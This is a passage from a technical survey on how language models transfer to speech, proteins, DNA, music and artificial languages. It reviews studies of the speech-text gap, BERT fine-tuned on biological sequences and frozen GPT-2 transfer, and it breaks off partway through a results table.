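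These numbers look better than they are because the questions have only two possible answers, so almost any disturbance will correct some wrong answers and also make some right answers wrong. Accuracy over all the questions rose by only 2.2, 2.0 and 0.5 points, against a gap of 12.8 points. Excess length therefore explains at most a small part of this model's gap. When Hsu and colleagues corrected the size mismatch by rescaling the speech vectors at the input layer to match the mean and spread of the text vectors, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 46.8%.

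### Forgetting and misalignment

Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) define the gap more broadly in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, as the difference between a speech model's accuracy on spoken questions and the accuracy the original text model had on written ones before any speech training. They divide this gap into forgetting and misalignment. Forgetting is the text ability the model lost while learning speech. Misalignment is the difference between how the trained model handles text and how it handles equivalent speech.

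They measure both by comparing predictions of the next word *w*. If *Q* is the original text model and *P* the speech-trained one, then for a written passage and a version of it with some stretches spoken,

forgetting = KL( Q(w | written) ‖ P(w | written) )

misalignment = KL( P(w | written) ‖ P(w | partly spoken) )

added up over many passages. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

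The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. A cascade is a speech recogniser followed by a text model. SALAD is the system Cuervo and colleagues built. A negative loss is an improvement.

| System | Text accuracy | Speech accuracy | Lost on text | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio 7B | 69.2 | 53.7 | 2.2 | 17.8 |
| DiVA 8B | 75.7 | 52.6 | 3.0 | 26.1 |
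| GLM-4-Voice 9B | 69.9 | 63.4 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 78.4 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| SALAD 3B | 76.9 | 72.0 | −0.5 | 4.6 |
| SALAD 7B | 82.2 | 75.4 | −0.9 | 6.2 |
| Cascade with Qwen2.5 3B | – | 73.8 | – | 2.5 |
| Cascade with Qwen2.5 7B | – | 79.4 | – | 2.2 |

GLM-4-Voice lost much of its ability with text, which accounts for about two thirds of its gap. Qwen2-Audio and DiVA lost little of theirs, and nearly all of their gap comes from misalignment. Fixing one problem may therefore not help with the other.

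To find out what causes each problem, Cuervo and colleagues trained many versions of the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on interleaved speech and text, scoring only the predictions of text. Some versions learned by ordinary next-token prediction, some by distillation, and some by a mix of the two. In distillation, the original Qwen2.5 receives the whole passage as text, while the speech model receives part of it as speech and trains to match the original's probabilities. The speech came from audiobooks and online recordings, which cover few subjects, or from a synthesiser reading 10 billion tokens of educational web pages.

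Among models trained on recordings, misalignment alone predicted 75% of the variation in speech accuracy, and adding forgetting explained only about 5% more. Misalignment grew with more ordinary training on the recordings. It was lower with ordinary training on the synthesised web pages but still grew, so covering more subjects did not solve the problem. Distillation on the recordings reduced misalignment, even when measured on the web pages. The estimated lower limit of misalignment with unlimited data was 0.32 when distillation made up a quarter of the training loss, 0.13 with distillation alone, and 0.04 when the distillation used the synthesised web pages.

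Misalignment explains only part of the gap. Models trained on the web pages by ordinary prediction outperformed others on speech despite being more misaligned, so training on a wide range of subjects seems to help in its own right.

SALAD combines the two lessons. The first stage distils Qwen2.5 on about 140,000 hours of recordings. The second stage sorts the web pages into 128 clusters by subject, measures misalignment on a small spoken sample of each, and synthesises more speech from the most misaligned clusters. The synthetic speech is only about 1% as much as the recorded speech, yet it raised the 3-billion-weight model from 68.5% to 72.0%. The choice of subjects mattered most for science. On one set of science questions, the model scored 76.7% after this selection and 71.9% when the extra pages were chosen evenly.

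SALAD performed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-Omni with less than a tenth as much speech data, and without losing any of its text model's abilities. Both SALAD models still did worse than a cascade built on the same text model, and the gap was larger for the larger model.

### Layers that expect words

*LF²AR* (Cuervo, Moumen et al., 2025, revised 2026) offers an explanation for why the same sentence produces different predictions when it arrives as speech rather than text. In this account, a language model divides work among its layers. The early layers combine small pieces into larger and more abstract ones, so that word pieces become words, phrases and meanings. The later layers work back from these abstractions to predict the next small piece.

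Each layer is therefore adapted to input at a certain level of abstraction. For example, the fifth layer might have an operation that responds to the word "harbour". In text the word arrives whole, but in speech it arrives in fragments, so by the fifth layer the network may have assembled only "har", and the operation may never start. The last layers have the opposite problem. After "the ship left the", the meaning of the sentence helps to predict "harbour", but after "har", the next unit depends mostly on the sounds just before it. If the last layers learn to follow those sounds, they lose some of their ability to predict words.

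Measurements in *MOSS-Speech* (2025) fit this account. The paper compared the vectors for a spoken sentence and its written form inside a 28-layer model. They became more alike over the first 11 layers, stayed roughly level for the next 14, and grew apart in the last three. *MOSS-Speech* therefore gives speech its own copy of the last four layers of Qwen3-8B, while text keeps the originals.

Cuervo and colleagues add layers at both ends. In LF²AR, speech passes through two new layers before it enters the pretrained backbone (late fusion) and two more after it leaves (late fission). Text skips the new layers and goes straight through the backbone. A third component, attention residuals, lets the output layers draw on any depth of the backbone. For each speech unit, a small selector gives every backbone layer *l* a weight *ω*, and the output layers receive the final vector plus a weighted mix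 of all of them:

input to the output layers = c_L + ω₁c₁ + ω₂c₂ + … + ω_L c_L

where *c₁* to *c_L* are the vectors at each layer. The weights add up to one and change from unit to unit, so the model can use meaning at the start of a word and local sounds in the middle of it.

The models with added layers started from SmolLM models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, and the new layers brought them to about 150 million, 400 million and 2 billion. The baseline had no added layers. Each batch was one third text, one third speech and one third interleaved text and speech. The speech data totaled 160,000 hours and was encoded in the same units that TWIST uses.

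They also trained the two smaller sizes on text rendered as images. A program drew 6.6 million Wikipedia articles in black and white and cut them into small patches, and the model predicted whether each pixel of the next patch was black. Rendered text is a useful test because it has the same words as ordinary text and no accent, intonation or background noise, so any gap between the two must come from the form of the input.

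Cuervo and colleagues used several measures to follow what happens at each layer:

- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the vectors vary in. They treat a higher number as a sign of richer, more abstract features.
- Word-level similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the same word in text and in speech or pixels, taken at the end of the word.
- Semantic alignment takes each passage's nearest neighbours according to the model and checks how many are also neighbours according to a separate network trained to judge meaning.
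- Three sets of probes measure how easily a small classifier can recover the current speech unit or patch, the next one, and the next written word.

The baseline kept the most low-level detail and did worst at predicting words. Adding input layers made the early vectors more abstract and more similar to those for text. Adding output layers stopped the end of the backbone from specialising in sounds or pixels. SpiRit-LM and GLM-4-Voice, which have no such layers, lost information about the next word in exactly the layers that specialised in speech. Removing attention residuals made little difference for rendered text, but it made the speech models carry much more acoustic detail through the backbone.

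The new layers improved results on written tests presented as images. The gains were largest when the question was an image and the answer was text, and modest when both were images. For speech, the 400-million-weight LF²AR beat the baseline built from the 1.7-billion-weight model on tests that mix speech and text. LF²AR's scores on these tests rose steeply with more computation, while the baseline's barely improved.

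Four extra layers might help simply by making a model bigger. To check, Cuervo and colleagues put the same four layers in different places and tested the models on the topic version of StoryCloze.

| 400-million-weight model | All text | All speech | Written story, spoken ending | Spoken story, written ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers before the backbone | 90.9 | 82.4 | 76.8 | 81.2 |
| Four layers after the backbone | 90.6 | 80.7 | 70.6 | 82.8 |
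| Two before and two after (LF²AR) | 91.3 | 84.6 | 80.9 | 85.0 |
| LF²AR with a fixed mix of layers | 90.8 | 84.0 | 80.1 | 83.9 |

Splitting the layers did best in every column, and its lead over the other two placements is statistically significant wherever speech is involved. The significance tests account for chance in the choice of stories but not for differences between training runs. The evidence for letting the mix of layers vary from unit to unit is weaker. Its largest advantage over a fixed mix is 1.1 points, which could easily be chance, given that the 2.2-point lead in the speech column had a *p*-value of 0.01.

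The changing mix put most of its weight on the early layers and the last one, and the model drew on the last layer mainly at word boundaries. When Cuervo and colleagues let the model skip the deep layers for units away from word boundaries, it ran 1.9 times as fast and its score on spoken stories fell by only 0.6 points. Standard software would not get this speed-up directly, because it stores results from every layer for every earlier token.

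The largest LF²AR scored 40.0% on written MMLU before speech training and 40.1% after, so it showed no loss of the knowledge MMLU tests. However, a third of its training data was ordinary text, which may have protected that knowledge as much as the architecture did. Its results were mixed against SpiRit-LM, a much larger model with 7 billion weights that trained on about five times as many tokens. LF²AR scored lower on spoken stories with written endings (87.1% against 94.3%) but higher on written stories with spoken endings (84.3% against 78.6%).

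Cuervo and colleagues list three limits. Speech and rendered text match written words almost one to one, unlike a photograph of a street. They tested no models with more than 2 billion weights. They also started from text models, whose layers already had established roles, and a model trained on several modalities from the beginning might be organised differently.

### Similar vectors, different answers

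Hsu and colleagues found that resemblance between speech and text vectors is not enough to close the gap between speech and text understanding. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities within one set of vectors matches the pattern within another. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, speech and text matched well in the middle layers. Qwen2-Audio showed no such match, which is consistent with the large misalignment in its test scores.

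Next they tracked the margin between the probabilities Qwen2.5-Omni gave to the right answer and to the other answer. On 233 questions that the model answered correctly only in their written form, the margin in the last six layers was 0.14 higher for text. On 107 that it answered correctly only in their spoken form, the margin was 0.23 higher for speech. These directions are expected, since the last layers produce the answer, but it is informative that the two versions diverged after their vectors had become similar.

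In the late layers, attention is more spread out for speech than for text. Where the model forms its answer, it needed about 3.7 times as many speech tokens as text tokens to cover 90% of its attention. When Hsu and colleagues concentrated this attention on fewer speech tokens without changing the input, the model's preference for one answer over the other became stronger. This shows a causal effect on the preference, but not that the model became more accurate, because the measure ignores whether the preferred answer is right. They also note that these models may have seen fewer reasoning problems in speech than in text, which could produce the same pattern.

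Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested whether speech models do anything that a cascade does not. Each cascade paired the speech recogniser Whisper with the same text model that the speech model was built on, so that any difference would come from how the system handles sound. Billa measured the agreement between the two systems' answers with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

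Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, agreed closely with its cascade, which transcribes the speech and passes the text to the same language model. Kappa was 0.93 for sorting news by topic, 0.78 for common-sense questions and 0.75 for sentiment. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of those cases, so those mistakes came from the text model, not from mishearing the speech. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappa from 0.54 to 0.85. Agreement also depended on the cascade using the same text model, since Ultravox's kappa on common-sense questions was only 0.65 against a cascade built on Qwen2.5.

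The logit lens showed written words appearing in the later layers of both models, as Sternberg and colleagues found in interleaved models. To test whether that text is enough to produce the answers, Billa gave the words readable in Ultravox's last layer to a separate copy of Llama. The copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (0.94) but hardly at all on sentiment (0.14), because a few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but losing a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

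He also erased the vector directions that predict the spoken words, and accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero on every task. Erasing the same number of random directions did far less damage. Billa concludes that the models need an internal transcript, but the result is ambiguous. A model that had only lost the spoken words would still guess one news topic in four correctly, so a score of zero suggests that the model could no longer write a usable answer. The erasure continued while it was writing, so it may have removed the ability to produce text along with the transcript.

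Cascades matched or beat the three open-weight speech models on tasks that can be solved from the words alone. Noise also affected them less. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the stronger cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on sentiment and common-sense questions, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7. Even on recognising emotion in dialogue, where sound should help, the open-weight models scored 30% to 44% and the cascade 52%. The speech models' vectors still contained information about pitch and loudness, but the models made little use of it.

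In a similar comparison by Hsu and colleagues, a cascade raised Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning score from 59.9% to 67.4% but lowered its MMLU score from 70.2% to 59.2%. They caution that transcribing a question also changes how the model receives its answer options.

### Encoders that form inside a model

Most speech models receive sound through a separately trained encoder such as HuBERT or Whisper, but some recent models do without one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that cuts audio into 40-millisecond pieces and images into patches, then turns each piece or patch into a token vector with little more than one matrix multiplication. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, October 2026) examines this model and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small.

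Neither seems to have begun as a text model. Google DeepMind says it trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma from scratch, on data that included audio and images. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports the same for the larger model in that family, so it is likely but not certain for the smaller one. These models therefore can't show what transfers from text, but they do show how a network arranges its layers when it learns text, sound and images together, a case LF²AR left open.

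The early layers work like an encoder. Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 1,000 recordings, each with several different prompts and pictures. Up to layer 12 of 48, the sound vectors hardly changed with the accompanying prompt and picture (CKA well above 0.9). In later layers they changed more and more. Image vectors showed the same pattern when paired with different captions.

A second experiment tested whether the model needs to combine the inputs early, using 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a recording. The text, picture and sound were processed separately through the first layers, then were joined at a chosen layer and processed together from there. Joining them at any layer up to 12 kept accuracy near the usual 40.4% for Gemma and 43.8% for Inkling-Small. Joining them later reduced Gemma's accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing and Inkling-Small's to about 37%.

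Within those early layers, sound goes through the stages that the layerwise account predicts. In Gemma, the vectors' similarity to a standard description of loudness at each frequency peaked at layer 3, their similarity to phonemes at layer 8 and their similarity to words at layer 9. Similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence began to rise at layer 10. HuBERT goes through a similar sequence. A text-trained backbone has no layers for turning sound into words, so speech encoders and LF²AR's added input layers have to do this.

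The built-in encoder is large for what it does. Harwath and colleagues trained small networks to imitate Gemma's first 12 layers on audio, and one with 7% as many weights kept most of the layers' performance. The built-in encoder does about as well as HuBERT at recognising keywords, speakers and emotions but worse at transcription. A recogniser built on Gemma's early layers got 9.6% of words wrong, compared with 3.6% for the larger HuBERT. Harwath and colleagues suggest starting the early layers from a pretrained encoder so that the network does not have to relearn these skills.

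## BERT on proteins, DNA and music

Unlike recorded speech, proteins, DNA and piano music don't contain words from a text model's training data, so the model's gain on these inputs can't come from shared content. Kao and Lee tested BERT on all three in 2021, alongside their experiments on swapped English.

The study used eight tasks on proteins, DNA and music. Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, and DNA has four letters. The music consisted of piano pieces reduced to sequences of pitches, with 128 possible pitches.

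- Localization: which part of the cell a protein goes to.
- Stability: how firmly a protein holds its folded shape.
- Fluorescence: how brightly a mutated version of a glowing protein shines.
- H3, H4 and H3K9ac: whether a stretch of yeast DNA wraps around certain histones, the proteins that pack DNA, or around histones with a particular chemical mark.
- Splice: whether a stretch of DNA contains a boundary between a part of a gene that the cell keeps and a part that it cuts out.
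- Composer: who wrote a piano piece.

Kao and Lee assigned a random word piece to each amino acid, DNA letter and pitch, then fine-tuned all of BERT on each task. They compared it with the same architecture trained from scratch, BERT with its word vectors replaced by random ones, and a specialist model where one existed. The protein specialist was PLUS, a transformer of BERT's size trained by masked prediction on protein sequences. The DNA specialist was Hilbert-CNN, a convolutional network with fewer than a million weights, compared with BERT's 110 million. Scores are averages of six runs, given as rank correlations multiplied by 100 for stability and fluorescence and as percentages correct for the other tasks.

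| Task | From scratch | BERT | BERT with new word vectors | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 57.8 | 64.1 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Stability | 62.2 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| Fluorescence | 28.4 | 58.4 | 37.4 | 63.0 |
| H3 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| H4 | 66.6 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| H3K9ac | 72.6 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Splice | 95.3 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Composer | 22.8 | 35.7 | 30.1 | – |

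BERT beat the network trained from scratch on all eight tasks. RoBERTa, ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and a BERT trained on Chinese also beat that network on average for proteins, DNA and music. The Chinese BERT had the best DNA average, so the gains don't depend on pretraining on English.

The fluorescence task accounts for two thirds of BERT's lead on proteins, and the H4 task for more than half of its lead on DNA. On fluorescence, the network trained from scratch seemed to get stuck early while BERT kept improving. On splice sites, BERT leads by about one point, which is fewer than two of the roughly 160 test sequences.

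Kao and Lee tuned the learning rate for the untrained network only on fluorescence and one English task, so it may have suited the other tasks less well. The untrained network's size is a bigger worry. Hilbert-CNN beat BERT on all three histone tasks with no pretraining and less than a hundredth of the weights, so a very large transformer was probably a poor choice for learning from about 13,000 to 25,000 stretches of DNA. BERT's text weights made up for much of that handicap, but the small network was still the better choice for classifying yeast DNA in 2021.

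### The choice of word pieces

Each of the six runs used a different random assignment of symbols to word pieces. The standard deviation of BERT's average across runs was 0.4 points on DNA and 1.2 on proteins, so the choice of word piece for each symbol evidently makes little difference.

The one exception was the spare entries in BERT's vocabulary, which never occurred in its training text. When Kao and Lee assigned the symbols to those, performance fell to the level of the network trained from scratch. This is odd because, in the column for new word vectors, fresh random vectors lowered BERT's score by two points or less on six of the eight tasks. Kao and Lee don't explain the difference. The spare vectors may have ended up so similar to one another that the backbone could hardly distinguish the symbols, but this is a guess.

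On ordinary English, BERT with fresh vectors did little better than a cold start. Fine-tuning had to learn thousands of vectors there, but only four for DNA and 20 for proteins. Music has 128 symbols and fewer than a thousand training pieces, and fresh vectors lowered the score by 5.6 points. The number of vectors doesn't explain the result on fluorescence, which lost 21 points with the same 20 symbols as the other protein tasks. Still, BERT with fresh vectors beat the cold start on every task, so a good part of the gain comes from the backbone.

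### Learning faster and generalising better

BERT's training loss fell faster than the cold start's on all the non-text tasks. BERT also did better on most tasks when Kao and Lee used only 1% of the data, a comparison that removes the effect of training speed. That 1% was about 100 proteins for localization and 135 stretches of DNA for H3. Kao and Lee left out splice sites and composers, for which 1% would have been about 29 and 10 examples.

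A hundred proteins are too few to determine 110 million weights. A huge number of different settings fit the proteins equally well, and the starting point influences which one training reaches. Starting from weights pretrained on text apparently leads to settings that work better on proteins outside the training set. The benefit is more than faster training, but it is unclear what in the pretrained weights causes it. The result is also weak evidence about larger datasets, where the data rule out more of the bad settings.

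### Explanations Kao and Lee tested

Perhaps BERT already processes proteins somewhat as a protein model does. Kao and Lee tested this with projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). This method takes the vectors that two networks compute for the same inputs, finds the directions in which the two sets correlate most strongly, and averages those correlations, giving more weight to the more important directions. On the fluorescence task, before any fine-tuning, the last layers of BERT and the protein model PLUS scored 0.729, while those of BERT and a random network scored 0.598. BERT was also more similar to PLUS than to the random network on the other two protein tasks.

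Kao and Lee think this similarity between BERT and PLUS is one possible reason for BERT's success. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because BERT also resembled a random network more than two random networks resembled each other (0.434). Part of BERT's high score with PLUS may therefore reflect something about BERT's vectors that raises its similarity to any network. Comparing PLUS with a random network gives clearer evidence, since PLUS scored 0.461 there, far below its 0.729 with BERT.

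Comparing the attention layers gave the opposite result. Kao and Lee paired the attention heads of two networks to minimize the total difference between their patterns, then measured the remaining difference. In almost every layer, BERT was further from PLUS than from a random network, both before and after fine-tuning. But this test is hard to pass, because a random network spreads its attention fairly evenly, and two trained networks that each concentrate on different positions can easily be further from each other than either is from an even spread.

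They also varied the pretraining data. One network trained on random tokens, and two trained on artificial languages of matched brackets. In the nested language, brackets close in the reverse of the order they opened, as in "( [ ] )", while in the flat one the pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". A fourth trained on Kannada, a language of southwestern India. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning on proteins.

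| Pretraining data | Fluorescence | Stability | Localization | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 29.4 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 48.5 |
| Random tokens | 36.6 | 53.7 | 57.7 | 49.3 |
| Flat brackets | 36.8 | 56.3 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
| Nested brackets | 47.9 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 57.0 |
| Kannada | 47.0 | 71.3 | 62.8 | 60.4 |

Kao and Lee conclude that natural language may have something in common with proteins, and that nesting alone doesn't explain BERT's gains. Pretraining on nested brackets adds 8.5 points, compared with 11.9 for Kannada, but most of the 8.5 comes from fluorescence, the task where the network trained from scratch got stuck. On stability, brackets add three points and Kannada adds twelve. So bracket training may mostly help a network that would otherwise train badly, while real language adds something more. Random tokens add almost nothing, which is evidence against the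 idea that any pretraining would give the network a better starting point.

Last, Kao and Lee tested three theories about what makes a network easy to train, using English rather than proteins. The first theory requires that a small change to the input produce a change of about the same size in the output. In BERT and ALBERT, most such changes shrank nearly to nothing. The second requires that different examples push the weights in similar directions. BERT met this condition better than a randomly initialized network did. ALBERT met it worse, yet still outperformed the random network. The third requires that the output stay steady when someone adds noise to the weights. Again, one of the two models met the condition better than the random network and the other met it worse.

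Roger and colleagues proposed that a pretrained network learns time series quickly because different series push its weights the same way. ALBERT's result on the second theory fits poorly with this mechanism, though such agreement may help some networks without being necessary. Kao and Lee found none of their candidate explanations sufficient. The most promising was similarity to PLUS, but this is a correlation, and they ran no intervention to test whether it is causal.

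### From music, code and brackets to language

If text training helps with proteins because the two share some structure, training on other structured data ought to help with text. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tested this a year earlier in *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020). They trained each LSTM on piano music, Java code without comments, artificial languages or a human language. They then froze the network and trained only new word vectors on Spanish. The two stages shared no vocabulary, so the frozen part could help only through what it had learned about connecting tokens. The table gives perplexity on Spanish, averaged over five runs (lower is better).

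| Trained on | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 513.7 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493.2 |
| Piano music | 256.2 |
| Nested pairs of tokens | 171.0 |
| Flat pairs of tokens | 170.3 |
| Java code | 139.1 |
| Turkish | 118.5 |
| English | 85.3 |
| Spanish | 52.3 |

Pretraining on music halved the perplexity, although the music data had only 310 distinct tokens, none of which looked like a Spanish word. Even Turkish, the least useful of the 12 human languages, beat code. The closer a human language's grammar was to Spanish, the better the network did. The shared-structure explanation predicts all of these results. But nested and flat pairs did equally well, so these LSTMs didn't need nesting in their pretraining data. The flat data differed from random words only in that each token appeared twice, at a distance typical of related words in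 Spanish, and this was enough to cut the perplexity by about two thirds.

The gap between music and random words probably overstates how much the networks learned from music. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, ran similar experiments on English with both LSTMs and transformers, and added a frozen network that had never been trained. Networks trained on random words did worse than the untrained network, especially LSTMs. When words are independent of each other, context doesn't help predict them, so training teaches the network to discard it. Ri and Tsuruoka confirmed this with small classifiers, which recovered less about neighbouring tokens from the outputs of networks trained on random words than from those of untrained networks.

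Ri and Tsuruoka also reached a different conclusion about nesting. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had used the same token to open and close a pair, whereas related words in a sentence, such as "I" and "am", are usually different. When Ri and Tsuruoka used different tokens for the two ends, the transformer did better with nested pairs than with flat ones, with a perplexity of 160.6 against 175.7. (The 175.7 may be a copying error, since the same mean and spread also appear for the LSTM trained on nested pairs.) With identical tokens, the transformer did better with flat pairs. Nested pairs again did better on a second test, in which the network identifies the grammatical links within English sentences.

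Ri and Tsuruoka suggest that pretraining transfers "position-aware context dependence", which means representing each token using its neighbours at particular positions. They think this may also explain why language models transfer to other modalities. It is closer to general sequence processing than to shared grammar, because it is useful for almost any sequence. It would explain why random tokens didn't help in Kao and Lee's protein experiment, but not why Kannada gave extra help. In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2021) found something similar when they pretrained transformers on artificial data and fine-tuned them on GLUE. Models did better when their pretraining data contained longer-range dependencies, but those pretrained on artificial data also tended to learn misleading shortcuts.

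More recent work keeps training the whole network on text. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* did this with tiny transformers of 33,000 to 400,000 weights. Pretraining on piano music lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 26% after the first pass through the data, and perplexity was still 11.8% lower later on. Rule-generated music, which mostly repeats and varies short motifs, transferred as well as real performances but needed three times as much data.

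Results are much less consistent in larger models. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, retested an earlier single-run result that brief training on brackets reduces the text a model needs by up to a third. They trained models on brackets and then on one of six European languages, repeating each set-up with three random seeds. Among the smallest models, with about 154 million weights outside the embeddings, 20 of 48 set-ups gained with every seed and 6 lost with every seed. In the other 22, brackets helped with some seeds and hurt with others. English gained in seven of its eight set-ups, whereas Albanian gained consistently in only one. Training on crossing brackets also did no more for languages with more crossing grammatical links, although it should have if the gains came from shared structure.

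These results make single-run comparisons in this area hard to trust, though they cast less doubt on Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's five-run averages. The results apply to networks that can overwrite their starting weights during training, which frozen networks can't do. Some transfer from brackets to language is real, but little of it reliably remains once the whole network trains on hundreds of millions of words.

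### Text weights against protein and DNA weights

Kao and Lee's comparison of BERT with PLUS is unusually direct because the two models have the same size and design and differ mainly in their pretraining data. PLUS averaged 69.3 on the three protein tasks and BERT averaged 64.4. Pretraining on text gave BERT about three quarters of the gain over training from scratch that pretraining on protein sequences gave PLUS. Protein models have since grown much larger. Lu and colleagues' experiments with frozen GPT-2 also raise the question of how much of the gain depends on updating the backbone.

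The size of any such gain depends on how well the same network learns from random weights. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) compared protein models with and without their pretrained weights on predicting the local shape of a protein chain. ProtBERT, a BERT trained on proteins, was competitive when pretrained but close to guessing from random weights. Newer designs, including Meta's ESM2, kept much of their accuracy without pretraining. ESM2 was the best pretrained model, but its lead over ProtModernBERT largely disappeared when both started from random weights. BERT-style networks may be bad at learning proteins from random weights, which would inflate the measured benefit of any pretraining, including on text.

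The results on DNA are much the same. Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, compared DNABERT-2, a transformer pretrained on the genomes of 135 species, with two convolutional networks, U-Net and ConvNova. They trained each model with and without pretraining on the genomes. The scores below are averages over ten yeast histone tasks, including the three that Kao and Lee used, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

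| Network | Pretrained on DNA | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | 56.0 | 42.3 |
| ConvNova | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| U-Net | 47.1 | 47.1 |

Pretraining raised the transformer's score by almost 14 points but didn't help the convolutional networks, and the transformer still finished only a point ahead of ConvNova. Convolutional networks look for short local patterns by design, while a transformer has to learn to do so. Pretraining on DNA may mostly teach the transformer this skill, and pretraining on text may have taught BERT a rougher version of it. The pretrained DNABERT-2 had a much larger lead, however, at predicting where regulatory proteins bind to human DNA, averaging 70 against 44 for ConvNova. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier findings that randomly initialised models can match pretrained genomic ones on histone marks and similar tasks.

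The clearest recent gain from text weights is in RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA whose strands fold back on themselves. Gautam, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Designing RNAs with Language Models*, trained networks to write a sequence that will fold into a given shape. They kept the backbone of the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5, replaced its input and output layers with small new ones, and trained it on 10 million pairs of shapes and sequences. On a standard set of 100 puzzles, they generated 10,000 candidates for each target shape, and the best candidate's probability of folding correctly averaged about 0.55. The same network trained from scratch did much worse, even with all 10 million pairs.

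If pretraining on language helps anywhere, it should help here, because Gautam and colleagues write each shape as a string of dots and nested brackets, and the network has to find the bracket that matches each position, as in Ri and Tsuruoka's artificial languages. However, the from-scratch networks look undertrained. A rule that fills positions at random, with fixed preferences for certain letters, did better than a scratch-trained network of another design at moderate numbers of candidates. Gautam and colleagues also didn't test a model pretrained on RNA. They say that the available ones either can't take a shape as input, can't write sequences, or group several letters into one token, which makes it hard to enforce the pairing rules.

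Others start from text models for convenience as much as for transfer. In *Speaking the Language of Science*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued training general language models on 45 billion tokens of proteins, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials. The models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, matched or beat specialist systems on a range of design tasks. With that much scientific data, the networks could have learned most of what they needed without pretraining on text, so the result is better evidence that one architecture can serve many sciences than that pretraining on text helps.

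A few researchers have tested whether something closer to knowledge or reasoning transfers. Wang (2025), in *Find Central Dogma Again*, trained a GPT-2 on DNA, proteins and seven human languages, then fine-tuned it to judge whether two English sentences mean the same. The model then matched proteins to stretches of DNA with 81% accuracy, apparently without having seen any such pairs labelled. But the label for a match was the one that had meant "different meaning" in English, and Wang's procedure lets the experimenter swap the two labels whenever accuracy falls below 50%. The model had found some difference between matching and mismatched pairs, but it hadn't carried over the idea of two strings meaning the same thing.

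*Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) argues that such carry-over shouldn't be expected from fine-tuning alone. For example, ProLLaMA, a text model fine-tuned on proteins, can still reason step by step in English but has no way to express that reasoning in amino acids. Gaber and colleagues' models kept separate facts for two copies of English, which suggests that carry-over would still be lacking even if ProLLaMA could express its reasoning in amino acids.

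*Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (2026) links a DNA model to a language model without training either model. The link improves the language model's answers about genes. The paper's controls indicate that the gain comes mainly from identifying which known human gene a sequence belongs to, in effect supplying the gene's name so that the language model can use what it learned about that gene from text.

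## Frozen GPT-2 on bit strings, images and proteins

Kao and Lee trained all of BERT's weights on proteins, so their gains could come from what the weights pretrained on text already computed or from what BERT learned during fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by keeping GPT-2's attention and feedforward layers fixed and training less than 0.1% of the weights, a method called frozen transfer.

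They suspected that attention layers trained on plentiful data, such as text, learn features that are useful for any sequence. They call this universal computation and define it as "the ability to learn representations for predictive learning across diverse modalities". The term sounds like a claim that GPT-2 can run any program, but it means only that one fixed backbone supports good predictions on many kinds of data. They chose seven tasks to test it:

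- Bit memory: the network restores the hidden bits in a copy of one of five strings, each 1,000 bits long.
- Bit XOR: the network receives two strings of five bits and marks the positions where they differ.
- ListOps: the network works out a nested expression such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], whose answer is 4.
- MNIST: the network names a handwritten digit from 64 small patches of the image.
- CIFAR-10: the network sorts small photographs into ten classes, again from 64 patches.
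- Pixel CIFAR-10: this uses the same photographs in grey, but each token is a single pixel. The network receives 1,024 tokens in a row and has to learn for itself which pixels are neighbours.
- Remote homology: the network assigns a protein to one of 1,195 folded shapes. The test proteins come from evolutionary groups that are absent from the training data.

### Text weights against other frozen backbones

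Lu and colleagues repeated the frozen set-up with four other backbones: one with ordinary random weights, one with random weights that had the same mean and spread in each layer as GPT-2's, one trained only on the bit-memory task, and a Vision Transformer trained to classify photographs. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task | GPT-2 (text) | Random | Random, GPT-2's mean and spread | Bit memory | Photographs |
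|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 75.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 35.4 | 37.4 |
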